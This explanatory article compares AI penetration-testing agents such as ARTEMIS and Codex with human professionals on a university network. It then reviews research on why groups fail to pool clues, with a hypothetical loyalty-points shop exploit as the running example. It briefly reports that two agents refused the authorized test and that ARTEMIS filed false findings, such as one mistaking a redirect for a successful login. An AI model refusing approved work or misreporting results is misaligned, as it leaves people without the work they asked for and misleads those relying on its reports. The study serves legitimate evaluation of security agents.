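| 4 | Person 4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
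| 13 | Person 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS took second place, only 5.2 points ahead of Person 2, who had noticed a vulnerable directory server early on but never went back to it. ARTEMIS earned 10 points for open access to the directory, and the same 10 points would have put Person 2 ahead. But ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, behind Person 4.

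The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten people when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none inside the research agent CyAgent. Codex reported the task complete in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, got stuck while surveying the network.

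ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the people did. The ten people submitted 71 reports, of which one was invalid and one a duplicate. The better version of ARTEMIS had 2 invalid reports out of 11, and the GPT-5 version had 4 invalid reports and a duplicate out of 11, although both had a component that tried to reproduce each finding before submission. In one case, ARTEMIS took a "200 OK" response to mean that it had logged in with a default password, and reported this as a finding. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen.

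False reports matter more when many searchers pool their results. Additional searchers find fewer and fewer new flaws but may well keep making new mistakes at the same rate, so the share of the pool worth reading can fall as the group grows.

### Counting the ten as a group

The people's 69 valid reports covered 49 distinct flaws, so only 20 were repeats. Much of this repetition came from the two flaws that most people found, presumably the TinyPilot exploit, which eight people found, and the one on the newer server, which six found. That leaves 55 reports for the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws had only one finder. On average, each person found about four flaws that nobody else did, and an eleventh professional would probably have added a few more.

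With 8,000 machines to search and about ten hours each, even ten identical people would have found different flaws if they had started in different places, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the ten had very different skills. Whatever the reason, pooling was very effective here. The group found almost four times as many flaws as its most productive members, who found 13 each.

The better ARTEMIS found its 9 flaws in 10 hours, while the group worked for about 100 hours in total. The ten people cost as much as about 34 ten-hour runs of ARTEMIS. For those runs to match the group's 49 flaws, the 33 additional ones would have needed to find an average of only 1.2 new flaws each.

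Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so nobody knows whether they would have done so. A follow-up experiment suggests that repetition would have helped somewhat. The researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. The hints had five levels of detail, and each trial lasted up to two hours. The agent found every flaw in at least one trial, so it was capable of exploiting all of them. More detail didn't always help, though. The agent found one flaw with the most detailed hint, missed it with the second most detailed and found it with the third. Luck seems to have played a part, so a second or third attempt could succeed where the first failed.

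But further runs would have shared some of the same weaknesses. ARTEMIS struggled with TinyPilot because it could not operate graphical programs, and 34 copies would all have had that limitation. Together they might have been equivalent to far fewer than 34 independent searchers.

ARTEMIS found flaws that the people missed. Judging by the report titles, these included open settings on a smart-lighting controller and a public file server hosting malware. The ten people and the agent together therefore found more real flaws than either did alone.

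The test also differed from a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Professional penetration tests usually last longer, one to two weeks, and some of the people might have gained more from the extra time than others.

### Results with newer models

ARTEMIS used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, 2026) reports that newer models substantially improve the results of the same penetration-testing software. Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford comparison with models from 2026.

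The closest substitute is the study by Yu and colleagues, who also ran an agent without human help on the network that their 40 participants attacked. The agent used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and had the same eight hours as each person. It found 22 valid flaws. The 20 people who worked without AI found 5.6 each on average, and half of them found two or fewer. Together, the 20 found 62 different flaws, almost three times the agent's total.

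The better ARTEMIS had found 1.3 times as many flaws as the average professional and 18 percent as many as the group. For the DeepSeek agent, the figures are 3.9 times and 35 percent. The higher figures are consistent with agents having improved, but the comparison is weak evidence of a trend because the studies differ in their networks, participants and rules for counting a flaw, and Yu and colleagues' group was twice as large.

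Three of the 20 people working without AI reached a machine on the internal network, but the agent did not. It kept working on one web application in the outer zone, where it found more flaws that did not get it any further. The most successful person scored 158 points for severity, about twice the agent's 76. If each person had an independent 15 percent chance of getting inside, at least one person in a group of 20 would do so 96 percent of the time. The agent's single failure is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, since even an agent that got inside in half of its runs would have a 50 percent chance of failing on its first run.

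Deciding where to look may still be harder for agents than carrying out an attack. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents on realistic networks, most agents did much better at attacking websites once they knew which addresses were vulnerable. GPT-5.5, since superseded, managed complex attacks but did not fully take over one of the networks.

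## Why groups fail to combine clues that members hold separately

Pooling people's separate findings works well when each exploit can be found by one person alone. But some exploits require combining several clues, which different people may hold. A nominal group misses such an exploit unless whoever compiles the findings notices that two of them fit together. An interacting group should do better, since its members can tell each other what they know. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, and most groups have combined their members' knowledge badly.

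### The student election experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave students descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. The participants read the descriptions, wrote down which candidate they preferred, handed the descriptions back and met in groups of four to agree on one.

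In some groups, every member had read everything. In others, each member's description left out 6 of the 16 attributes of each candidate, although the four members together still had all of them. In one version, the researchers divided the facts so that every member got the same wrong impression:

| Candidate | All the facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative |
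| B | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 4 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

Every member read about B's four strengths and A's four weaknesses. Each also read about two of A's strengths and one of B's weaknesses that nobody else in the group knew about. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can find the right answer only by combining facts that each holds alone. Facts that every member knows are shared information, and facts that only one member knows are unique information.

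When everyone had all the facts, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18 percent of 38 groups when the facts were divided among members. In some of the divided groups, half the members had reason to prefer B and half had reason to prefer C. The gap is an example of process loss, the amount by which a group falls short of what its members' abilities and knowledge would allow.

Discussion did not correct the wrong impression. In the version shown in the table, 61 percent of members preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent afterwards, while support for A fell from 25 to 20 percent. Over the whole experiment, 47 groups started with one candidate ahead, and 43 of them chose that candidate. Only seven groups with divided facts chose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

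The researchers had warned participants that other members might have information they lacked, but participants still learned little from the discussion that they didn't already know. Afterwards, they remembered more of the winner's strengths but not clearly more of its weaknesses.

### An exploit in two halves

The same thing could happen to people looking for exploits. Suppose four testers are trying to cheat an online shop with a loyalty scheme. Ana has noticed that customers can cancel any order within an hour and get their loyalty points back. Ben has noticed that customers can buy gift cards with points and receive them by email immediately. Neither fact looks like a flaw, and a shop might well advertise both. Together they make an exploit, because a tester can buy a gift card with points, spend it, cancel the order to get the points back, and repeat.

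Together, the four testers know everything they need to cheat the shop. All four have also seen the search page print a strange error message. The message doesn't lead to an exploit in this example, but it looks promising, so the team will probably spend the afternoon investigating it.

### How often a fact comes up

Stasser and Titus explain their result with a model of biased sampling. Groups usually discuss only a sample of what their members know, and a fact is more likely to come up if many members know it. Members also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer.

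The number of holders can do a lot of damage even if nobody has a preference. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, a fact with k holders comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is the formula for separate searchers again, with speaking up in place of finding. For p = 0.3, it gives:

| People who know each fact | One particular fact comes up | Two particular facts both come up |
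|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 26% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% |

The testers therefore discuss the error message 76 percent of the time, but Ana's and Ben's facts both come up only 9 percent of the time, even though nobody is careless or hiding anything. If the exploit had three parts, each known to only one tester, all three would come up less than 3 percent of the time. A bigger team widens the gap. With ten testers, the error message comes up 97 percent of the time, while both halves of the exploit still come up only 9 percent of the time.

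Real conversations are less random than this. Ana's remark about cancelled orders might remind Ben of the gift cards, in which case 9 percent is too low. If the group spent the whole meeting on the error message, 9 percent would be too high.

Uneven sampling can also lead a group to the wrong choice when it weighs everything it hears correctly. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the election with money. Participants earned $1 for each positive attribute of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one. In one round, the researchers divided the facts as in the 1985 table, so A was worth $6 and B only $2. If members remember each fact with probability p and mention everything they remember, the candidates appear on average to be worth

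A: 8p − 2s

B: 4s − 2p

where s = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ is the chance that a shared fact comes up. With p = 0.3, A seems to be worth $0.88 and B $2.44. A doesn't overtake B until p reaches about 0.58, and the participants in this experiment remembered only a third of what they had read.

### How large the effect is

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) is the largest statistical summary of hidden-profile experiments, covering 65 studies and 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. This is presumably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of success rates would put hidden-profile groups at 12.5 percent at most, and several well-known experiments found higher rates. If groups with full information succeed 83 percent of the time, odds eight times lower correspond to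 a success rate of about 38 percent.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including some ordinary working teams. The correlation between sharing information and performing well was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was higher for sharing unique information (0.50) than for general openness (0.32). These figures may somewhat overstate the relationship, because the correlation was only 0.21 in the eight studies that used objective measures of performance, such as profit or the score in a simulation.

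They also found that teams share information least when sharing would help them most. Teams shared more when more of their members could have solved the problem alone (0.52), and somewhat more when their members were similar (0.22). People searching separately for exploits are less likely to miss the same things if they are varied, but variety within a team may make members a little less likely to tell each other what they have found.

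Most participants in hidden-profile experiments have been students, but physicians have shown the same bias. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave two invented medical cases to teams of three physicians. The teams were more likely to mention shared facts about the patients than unique ones, and they mentioned the shared ones earlier.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that the decisive facts never come up. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much the group discussed information that only one member held. Members may keep such information to themselves partly for social reasons. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people may seem more capable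 when they mention things that others already know. But Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, think the bias towards shared facts matters less than how little information groups exchange overall.

A second group of researchers blames the preferences that members form early. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, removed the discussion. Each participant read incomplete information about some job candidates, then a made-up transcript in which a group exchanged all the facts. Hardly anyone with a hidden profile found the best candidate. Participants had rated facts that supported their first choice as better than facts that contradicted it. People may do this without being stubborn, because they may examine a surprising fact more closely than an expected one and so find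 more wrong with it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, estimate that early preferences would cause almost half of groups to fail even if members exchanged all their information and had no trouble coordinating.

Group members may also distrust a fact that only one of them holds, because nobody else can confirm it. There is evidence that a fact seems more accurate and relevant when another member confirms it. To separate the effect of distrust from that of early preferences, Faulmüller and colleagues led some participants to prefer one wrong candidate and then showed them a transcript in which the confirmed facts favoured another. They concluded that people stick to their first choice even when nobody has confirmed the facts behind it. Groups can therefore fail to combine their clues without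 distrust, although distrust may add to the problem.

Lightle and colleagues argue that much of the failure comes from faulty memory. In their first experiment, groups working from memory found the best candidate in 2 of 18 decisions, which is worse than guessing. In their second, they cut the attributes to seven per candidate, and members remembered 85 percent of their facts correctly. If the groups had mentioned and used everything they remembered, they should have found the best candidate 78 percent of the time. They found it in 14 of 40 decisions, or 35 percent.

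The main problem was that members remembered 13 percent of the facts wrongly. Members made 141 mistakes about shared facts, and their groups corrected 124 of them, because somebody else usually remembered the right version. Nobody could correct a mistake about a unique fact. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67 percent of the time if they had corrected both kinds of mistake at the same rate. In the shop example, if Ben wrongly remembers that gift cards take a day to arrive, the group misses the exploit because nobody else can correct him.

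On this account, groups fail because the problem is designed so that ordinary forgetting and correction both favour the wrong answer, not because groups are particularly bad at discussion. This also explains why groups talk so much about what everyone knows, since members remember it differently and have to sort out the conflicts.

The best evidence for the memory explanation comes from groups whose members could take their information sheets into the meeting. All 12 decisions were then correct. In the last round, every group chose A, even though 88 percent of members had preferred the wrong candidate, B, beforehand. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of early preferences or distrust. However, Lightle and colleagues used bare ratings and a formula for adding them up, which left members nothing to argue about. In other experiments, members had to decide how much it matters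 that an applicant is said to be a know-it-all, and people who already have a favourite can easily dismiss such a fact. Memory probably matters more than early preferences when the meaning of the facts is clear, but less when it is open to dispute.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Written records look like the most effective remedy. Success rose from 2 in 18 to 12 in 12 when members could keep their sheets. The rounds with sheets always came last and used the same 24 people, so practice may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large jump. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* tested a related method on individual decisions. People were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option if they listed all the information and sorted it by option.

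Disagreement also helps. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four applicants. The researchers first asked each participant for a preference and then put together groups that agreed or disagreed:

| Members before the discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
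| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have worked mainly by making groups talk more. Groups that disagreed spent about 26 minutes on the decision and brought up 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, members mentioned no facts and stopped once they had exchanged preferences and seen that they were the same.

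The improvement from 7 to 26 percent is barely statistically significant. In 1985, Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help but found no sign that it did, although their way of creating disagreement didn't work very well. The larger improvement, to 62 percent, required a member who already preferred the right applicant, which nobody can arrange without knowing who the right applicant is.

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to disagree. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Groups would need the most help with stronger hidden profiles, but according to the paper, the benefit may be smaller in those cases.

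A group can delay sharing preferences with almost no effort. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments in which people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and were less likely to solve the hidden profile. Three of the experiments used invented preferences. In the fourth, described in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010), 60 groups of three students met face to face, with the same result. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90 percent of group discussions begin with an exchange of preferences. The testers could instead read out everything odd they had noticed, and only then say which lead looked best.

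The evidence for assigned expertise is less direct. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* reports that members whom others already regard as capable, such as experts and leaders, bring up more unique information than other members. If everyone knows that Ben is the expert on gift cards, he may find it easier to mention an unexciting fact about them, and the others may take it more seriously. Lightle and colleagues object that nobody could correct an expert like Ben if he were wrong, and they recommend some duplication of work instead. The sampling model supports this recommendation, since giving each fact a second holder raises from 9 to 26 percent the chance that both halves of the exploit come up. But if two testers have to examine every part of the shop, the team covers half as much in the same time.

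Whether members know each other may also matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a criminal case to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same evidence, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when members held critical clues separately. A standing red team may therefore be better than a newly assembled one at putting together an exploit when different members know different parts of it.

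### Security teams

No published experiment appears to have tested hidden profiles on people who look for exploits. The closest is *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014), which studied defenders. Rajivan recruited 30 teams of three on a university campus and trained them briefly in the basics of network attacks. Each person then received eight reports of suspicious events. Four described attacks that at least one teammate also had a report on. Two looked like isolated incidents, but each was part of a larger attack, and each teammate had another part. The last two were isolated incidents. The teams had 25 minutes to work out which larger attacks were under way.

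In the first session, 63 percent of all mentions were of the shared attacks and 16 percent were of parts of the hidden ones. If every member had read out all eight reports, the figures would have been 50 and 25 percent. So part of the imbalance came from how many people held each report, as in the sampling model, and the rest came from what the teams chose to focus on. Participants could look at their reports throughout the discussion, so forgetting can't be the main reason. Written records were apparently not enough for these teams, perhaps because there was no formula for combining the facts.

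In the second session, some teams kept using slides, some switched to a wiki, and some got a display that drew lines between related reports. Teams with slides detected an average of 1.8 parts of the hidden attacks, those with the wiki 0.8, and those with the display 3.7, out of what seems to have been a maximum of six. The display made a big difference, but it also showed the teams much of the solution. Rajivan had entered its links by hand, whereas a real tool would have to find them itself.

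Rajivan's participants were not professionals, and their task was to recognise attacks rather than invent them. Professional defenders may also withhold findings from each other, because some employers reward the individual who detects an attack. People looking for exploits probably also talk too much about what they all know, but it is uncertain how much this hinders them.

The testers should have an easier task in one respect than the groups in these experiments, because they can test an exploit. Nobody could prove that candidate A was best, and Stasser and Titus meant only that most of the available facts supported A. Once Ana and Ben have both shared what they know and somebody sees the connection, a test takes a few minutes, and a free gift card would persuade even testers who favored the search page. Anyone with access to the shop can also check Ben's claim that gift cards arrive immediately,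 so distrust and faulty memory should do less harm. The testers don't even need to agree, because one of them can try the idea while the others keep working on the error message.

Some evidence suggests that a provable answer makes groups share more information. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery, some believing they had enough evidence to solve it and others believing they did not. Across five studies that compared more and less provable tasks, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.45 between provability and the amount of information shared. The bias towards facts that all members already knew was smaller on provable tasks, but still large. Being able to test an exploit also doesn't help until members have mentioned both halves of it.

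In another respect, looking for exploits is much harder, because testers don't get a list of possible answers. In the experiments on student elections and on hiring an airline pilot, participants knew that they were choosing among three or four candidates, and every fact was labeled with a candidate's name. Ana doesn't know that the cancellation rule is a clue, so the chance that she mentions it may be much lower than the 30 percent in the example. Even if she and Ben both speak, somebody still has to see that the two facts belong together.

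Even if members shared everything they noticed, they could still fail to combine the right clues. Suppose that each of four testers has noticed 50 harmless quirks that the others haven't. There are 15,000 ways to pair quirks from different testers, and trying them all at one minute per pair would take 250 hours. People therefore have to guess which pairs are worth trying. A program could try many more of them, provided that the testers had written down the quirks.

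## When a group that talks beats its best member

A team that talks can put together an exploit like Ana and Ben's, but talking also takes time and can draw everybody towards the same lead. Whether it helps on balance depends on what the same people would have achieved without it. Researchers use three baselines:

- The average member: does the group do better than one person picked at random?
- The best member: does it do better than whichever member would perform best alone?
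- A nominal group of the same size: does it do better than the same number of people who work separately and pool their results?

On a puzzle with one right answer, a nominal group, whose members work separately and pool their answers, does exactly as well as its best member. On a task with many answers, it can do much better than its best member. Suppose a team of four works together and finds 12 flaws in a program. Its best member would have found 8 alone, and the four would have found 20 different flaws between them if they had worked separately. The team beats its best member, but working together makes it miss eight flaws that a nominal group of the same people would have found.

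The fact that a group beats its average member proves very little. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, groups of three solved 73.7 percent of problems and individuals solved 56.3 percent. If three people each had an independent 56.3 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them would solve it about 92 percent of the time, so the groups' lead may come simply from having more people.

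### Process loss and "truth wins"

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), summarised the cost of working together in a formula:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made perfect use of its members' abilities and knowledge. Process loss comes from bad coordination, such as members talking over each other or ignoring the person who is right, and from members making less effort because they expect others to do the work. The formula has no term for gains, so a group can reach its potential but never exceed it. Later researchers added one because members sometimes give each other ideas that nobody would have had alone.

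Process loss should be small on a puzzle if the group follows a rule that psychologists call "truth wins", under which the group adopts the right answer if at least one member has it. The group's chance of success is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as for separate searchers. The rule depends on the answer being demonstrable, for which the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues gave four conditions. The members must share a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to find the solution. Those who can't solve the problem must be able to recognise the solution, and the member who has it must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

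The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, meets these conditions. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Few people see this by themselves, but it is hard to dispute once someone points it out.

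According to *Making better decisions in groups*, 10 to 20 percent of individuals solve the puzzle, compared with about 70 percent of groups. Under the "truth wins" rule, a group succeeds whenever at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, so groups of five should succeed between 41 and 67 percent of the time. The rule therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and some groups may have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

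### Groups that beat the best of several individuals

Laughlin's own experiments with letters and numbers provide some of the best evidence that this happens. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), each of ten letters stood for a different number, and participants had to find out which. On each trial they did the following:

1. They proposed an equation in letters, such as A + B.
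2. They received the answer, also in letters.
3. They proposed a hypothesis about the code.
4. They learned whether the hypothesis was correct.

A clever equation can reveal a lot. For example, if the ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, they add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten gives the letters for 4 and 5 in a single trial. A member who thinks of this trick can explain it in one sentence, and the others can check it immediately.

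Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. They also needed fewer trials than pairs, but groups of three did as well as groups of five. On a single puzzle the best individual is also the strictest baseline, so talking gave these groups something that pooling would not have. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found that on similar puzzles, groups of three also outperformed the best individuals in nominal groups.

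Laughlin's experiment measured the number of trials, though, not the hours of work. Three people who solve a puzzle in slightly fewer trials than the best of them would have needed alone may still use almost three times as much working time. For people looking for exploits, saving trials helps most when each attempt is expensive or risky, for instance when a system locks out an attacker after a few wrong guesses. It helps much less when attempts involve no expense or risk.

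The group's advantage also shrinks when a right answer is harder to prove. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four individuals at working out hidden rules. The groups proposed correct rules only about as well as the second-best individual, but they matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. This makes sense because one counterexample can refute a rule, while no number of examples quite proves it. If members accept an answer only when at least two of them support it, a group should perform at about the level of its second-best member.

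### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

Groups that talk usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments that compared talking groups with nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

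Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. One possibility was that people try less hard in a group because nobody will know who contributed what. In the first experiment, they told some participants that they would be assessed individually and others that their ideas would be pooled. Individual assessment raised the average for groups of four from 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised the average for nominal groups from 65 to 84, so the gap remained.

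Talking groups might also produce fewer ideas because people keep some to themselves for fear of looking foolish. People working alone produced far fewer ideas when they thought that judges or fellow students would evaluate them. But a third experiment varied this fear in both kinds of group, and nominal groups produced about twice as many ideas as talking groups whether the fear was low (92 ideas against 44) or high (72 against 38). The gap was smaller when the fear was high, but not by a statistically significant amount.

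The fourth experiment tested whether the problem was having to wait for a turn to speak. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment, some around a table and others in separate rooms. In some of the rooms, lights showed when another member was talking, and participants could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Setting | Waited for a turn | Heard the others | Ideas per four people |
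|---|---|---|---|
| Around a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms with lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms with lights they could ignore | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms without lights | No | No | 106 |

Participants who could speak whenever they liked produced about twice as many ideas as those who had to wait for a turn, even when those waiting could not hear anyone else. Each row covers only three groups of four, so the differences among the first three rows mean little, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is too large to put down to chance. The groups around the table talked for only 73 percent of the session, so they had not run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few unspoken ideas in mind, so they stop developing new ones while they wait. If so, letting members write their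 ideas down should help.

The groups that talked lost good ideas as well as bad ones. In the first experiment, the average quality of ideas was about the same in both kinds of group, so the nominal groups, which produced more ideas, also produced more good ones. Under individual assessment, they produced 13 good ideas, compared with 3 for the groups that talked.

### How the task changes the result

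In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether task complexity determines when groups do better. They gave 1,200 people a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student was worth a different amount in each room, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as not making two particular students neighbours. The researchers could make the puzzle more complex by adding students, rooms and rules while keeping everything else the same. They first measured how well everyone did alone, then randomly assigned people to work in groups or alone.

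On the most complex puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and more efficient than the most efficient ones, but on simple puzzles they were not. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, a summary of the research, explains that the advantage came from speed. The groups' solutions got worse as the puzzles became more complex, but their gain in speed outweighed this loss in quality. So someone who wants only the best solution, however long it takes, would have less reason to prefer a group.

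In a later experiment, the effect of complexity depended on the task. *The Task Space* describes 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, which 1,231 people did alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93 percent of the 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size, but they beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26 percent. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse to 60 percent better than the best individual.

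The room puzzle was among the 20 tasks. Greater complexity again increased the groups' advantage over the average individual, but this time the groups did not beat the best individual, perhaps because the two experiments scored performance differently. In a whack-a-mole game, greater complexity made groups do worse compared with individuals.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words and especially badly at moral dilemmas. They also beat the best individual at making words out of given letters but not at writing advertisements, although both tasks need creativity. Anyone can check whether a word exists, but a group can argue for a long time about whether an advertisement is appealing. The researchers did not vary how easily people could show that an answer was correct while keeping the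 rest of a task the same, so other differences between the 20 tasks may explain part of the pattern.

Groups in this experiment did better than the best individual at some tasks that involve producing ideas. This is consistent with the research on brainstorming, which compares a group with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working separately. Groups that had to think of ways to sort food into categories produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately could have produced up to three times as many, if all of them were as good as the best and none of their ideas overlapped. The pooled list is the better comparison for someone who wants as many exploits as possible, and by that standard 1.6 is a poor result for three people and a worse one for six.

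### Are some groups generally better than others?

If some groups are good at almost everything, an owner could choose a red team by testing candidate groups on a few short tasks. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, claimed that such groups exist. They gave groups varied tasks and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many scores. Psychologists also use it to estimate general intelligence in individuals.

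*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* summarises results from 192 groups. A single factor accounted for 43 to 44 percent of the variation in the groups' scores. This factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for playing checkers against a computer and 0.28 for architectural design. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took roughly equal turns in conversation.

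The 43 percent sounds more impressive than it is. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor's share of the variation is approximately

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the six tasks were unrelated, the first factor would still account for 17 percent of the variance. A share of 43 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between any two tasks. Groups that do well on one task tend to do well on another, but with many exceptions.

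Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The structure of group task performance*, reanalysed data from Woolley's team and others and concluded that the evidence did not support a general factor. They found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the individual tasks. They also showed that a few groups who hardly tried could create the appearance of a general factor by scoring badly on everything. Studies by Bates and Gupta also challenged the idea, attributing around 80 percent of the differences between groups to their members' average IQ, according to *High-performing teams*. If so, the best way to assemble a good group would be to recruit clever people.

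Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, replied with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger sample makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but Woolley was one of the researchers, and part of the dispute is whether others can reproduce the result. *g versus c*, a review of 14 studies, found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded and every independent attempt had failed at least partly, though only 7 of its 19 samples were independent.

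Differences in the tasks, or in how carefully researchers ran the sessions, might explain the division. But choosing a red team by its score on such a test seems unwise until independent teams can reproduce the factor reliably. Even in the original studies, the factor accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in performance on the design task (a correlation of 0.28).

### Does diversity beat ability?

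Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different claim about choosing members in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They proved a theorem about imaginary problem solvers. Each starts from some solution, moves to one that is at least as good, and stops when their own method can't improve it. A group works as a relay, in which the next solver takes over when one gets stuck, until nobody can make progress.

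The theorem assumes that

- no solver reaches the best possible solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it;
- one type of solver does better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page then draw a very large pool of solvers at random, in which each type can appear many times. They prove that, for suitable pool and group sizes, a group chosen at random from the available types outperforms an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

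In the proof, a large enough random group contains every type of solver, so by the second assumption somebody can improve on any solution short of the best, and the group reaches the best one. The pool also contains many copies of the single best type, so the group of "best individuals" consists entirely of those copies. They all get stuck at the same solutions, and by the first assumption some of those solutions are not the best.

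The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions practically contain the conclusion and its "able" group consists of copies of one person. The theorem doesn't cover a group of excellent people who differ from each other, which is what most employers would try to hire. This criticism seems right. The theorem then supports only the familiar point that 20 testers with the same training may be no better than one.

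Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best solvers were not copies of one another. Solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle, and each could check the numbers at three distances ahead, up to 12 places away. Ten solvers chosen at random averaged about 94.5 out of 100, compared with about 92.6 for the ten best. Thompson attributed this advantage to random selection rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain it.

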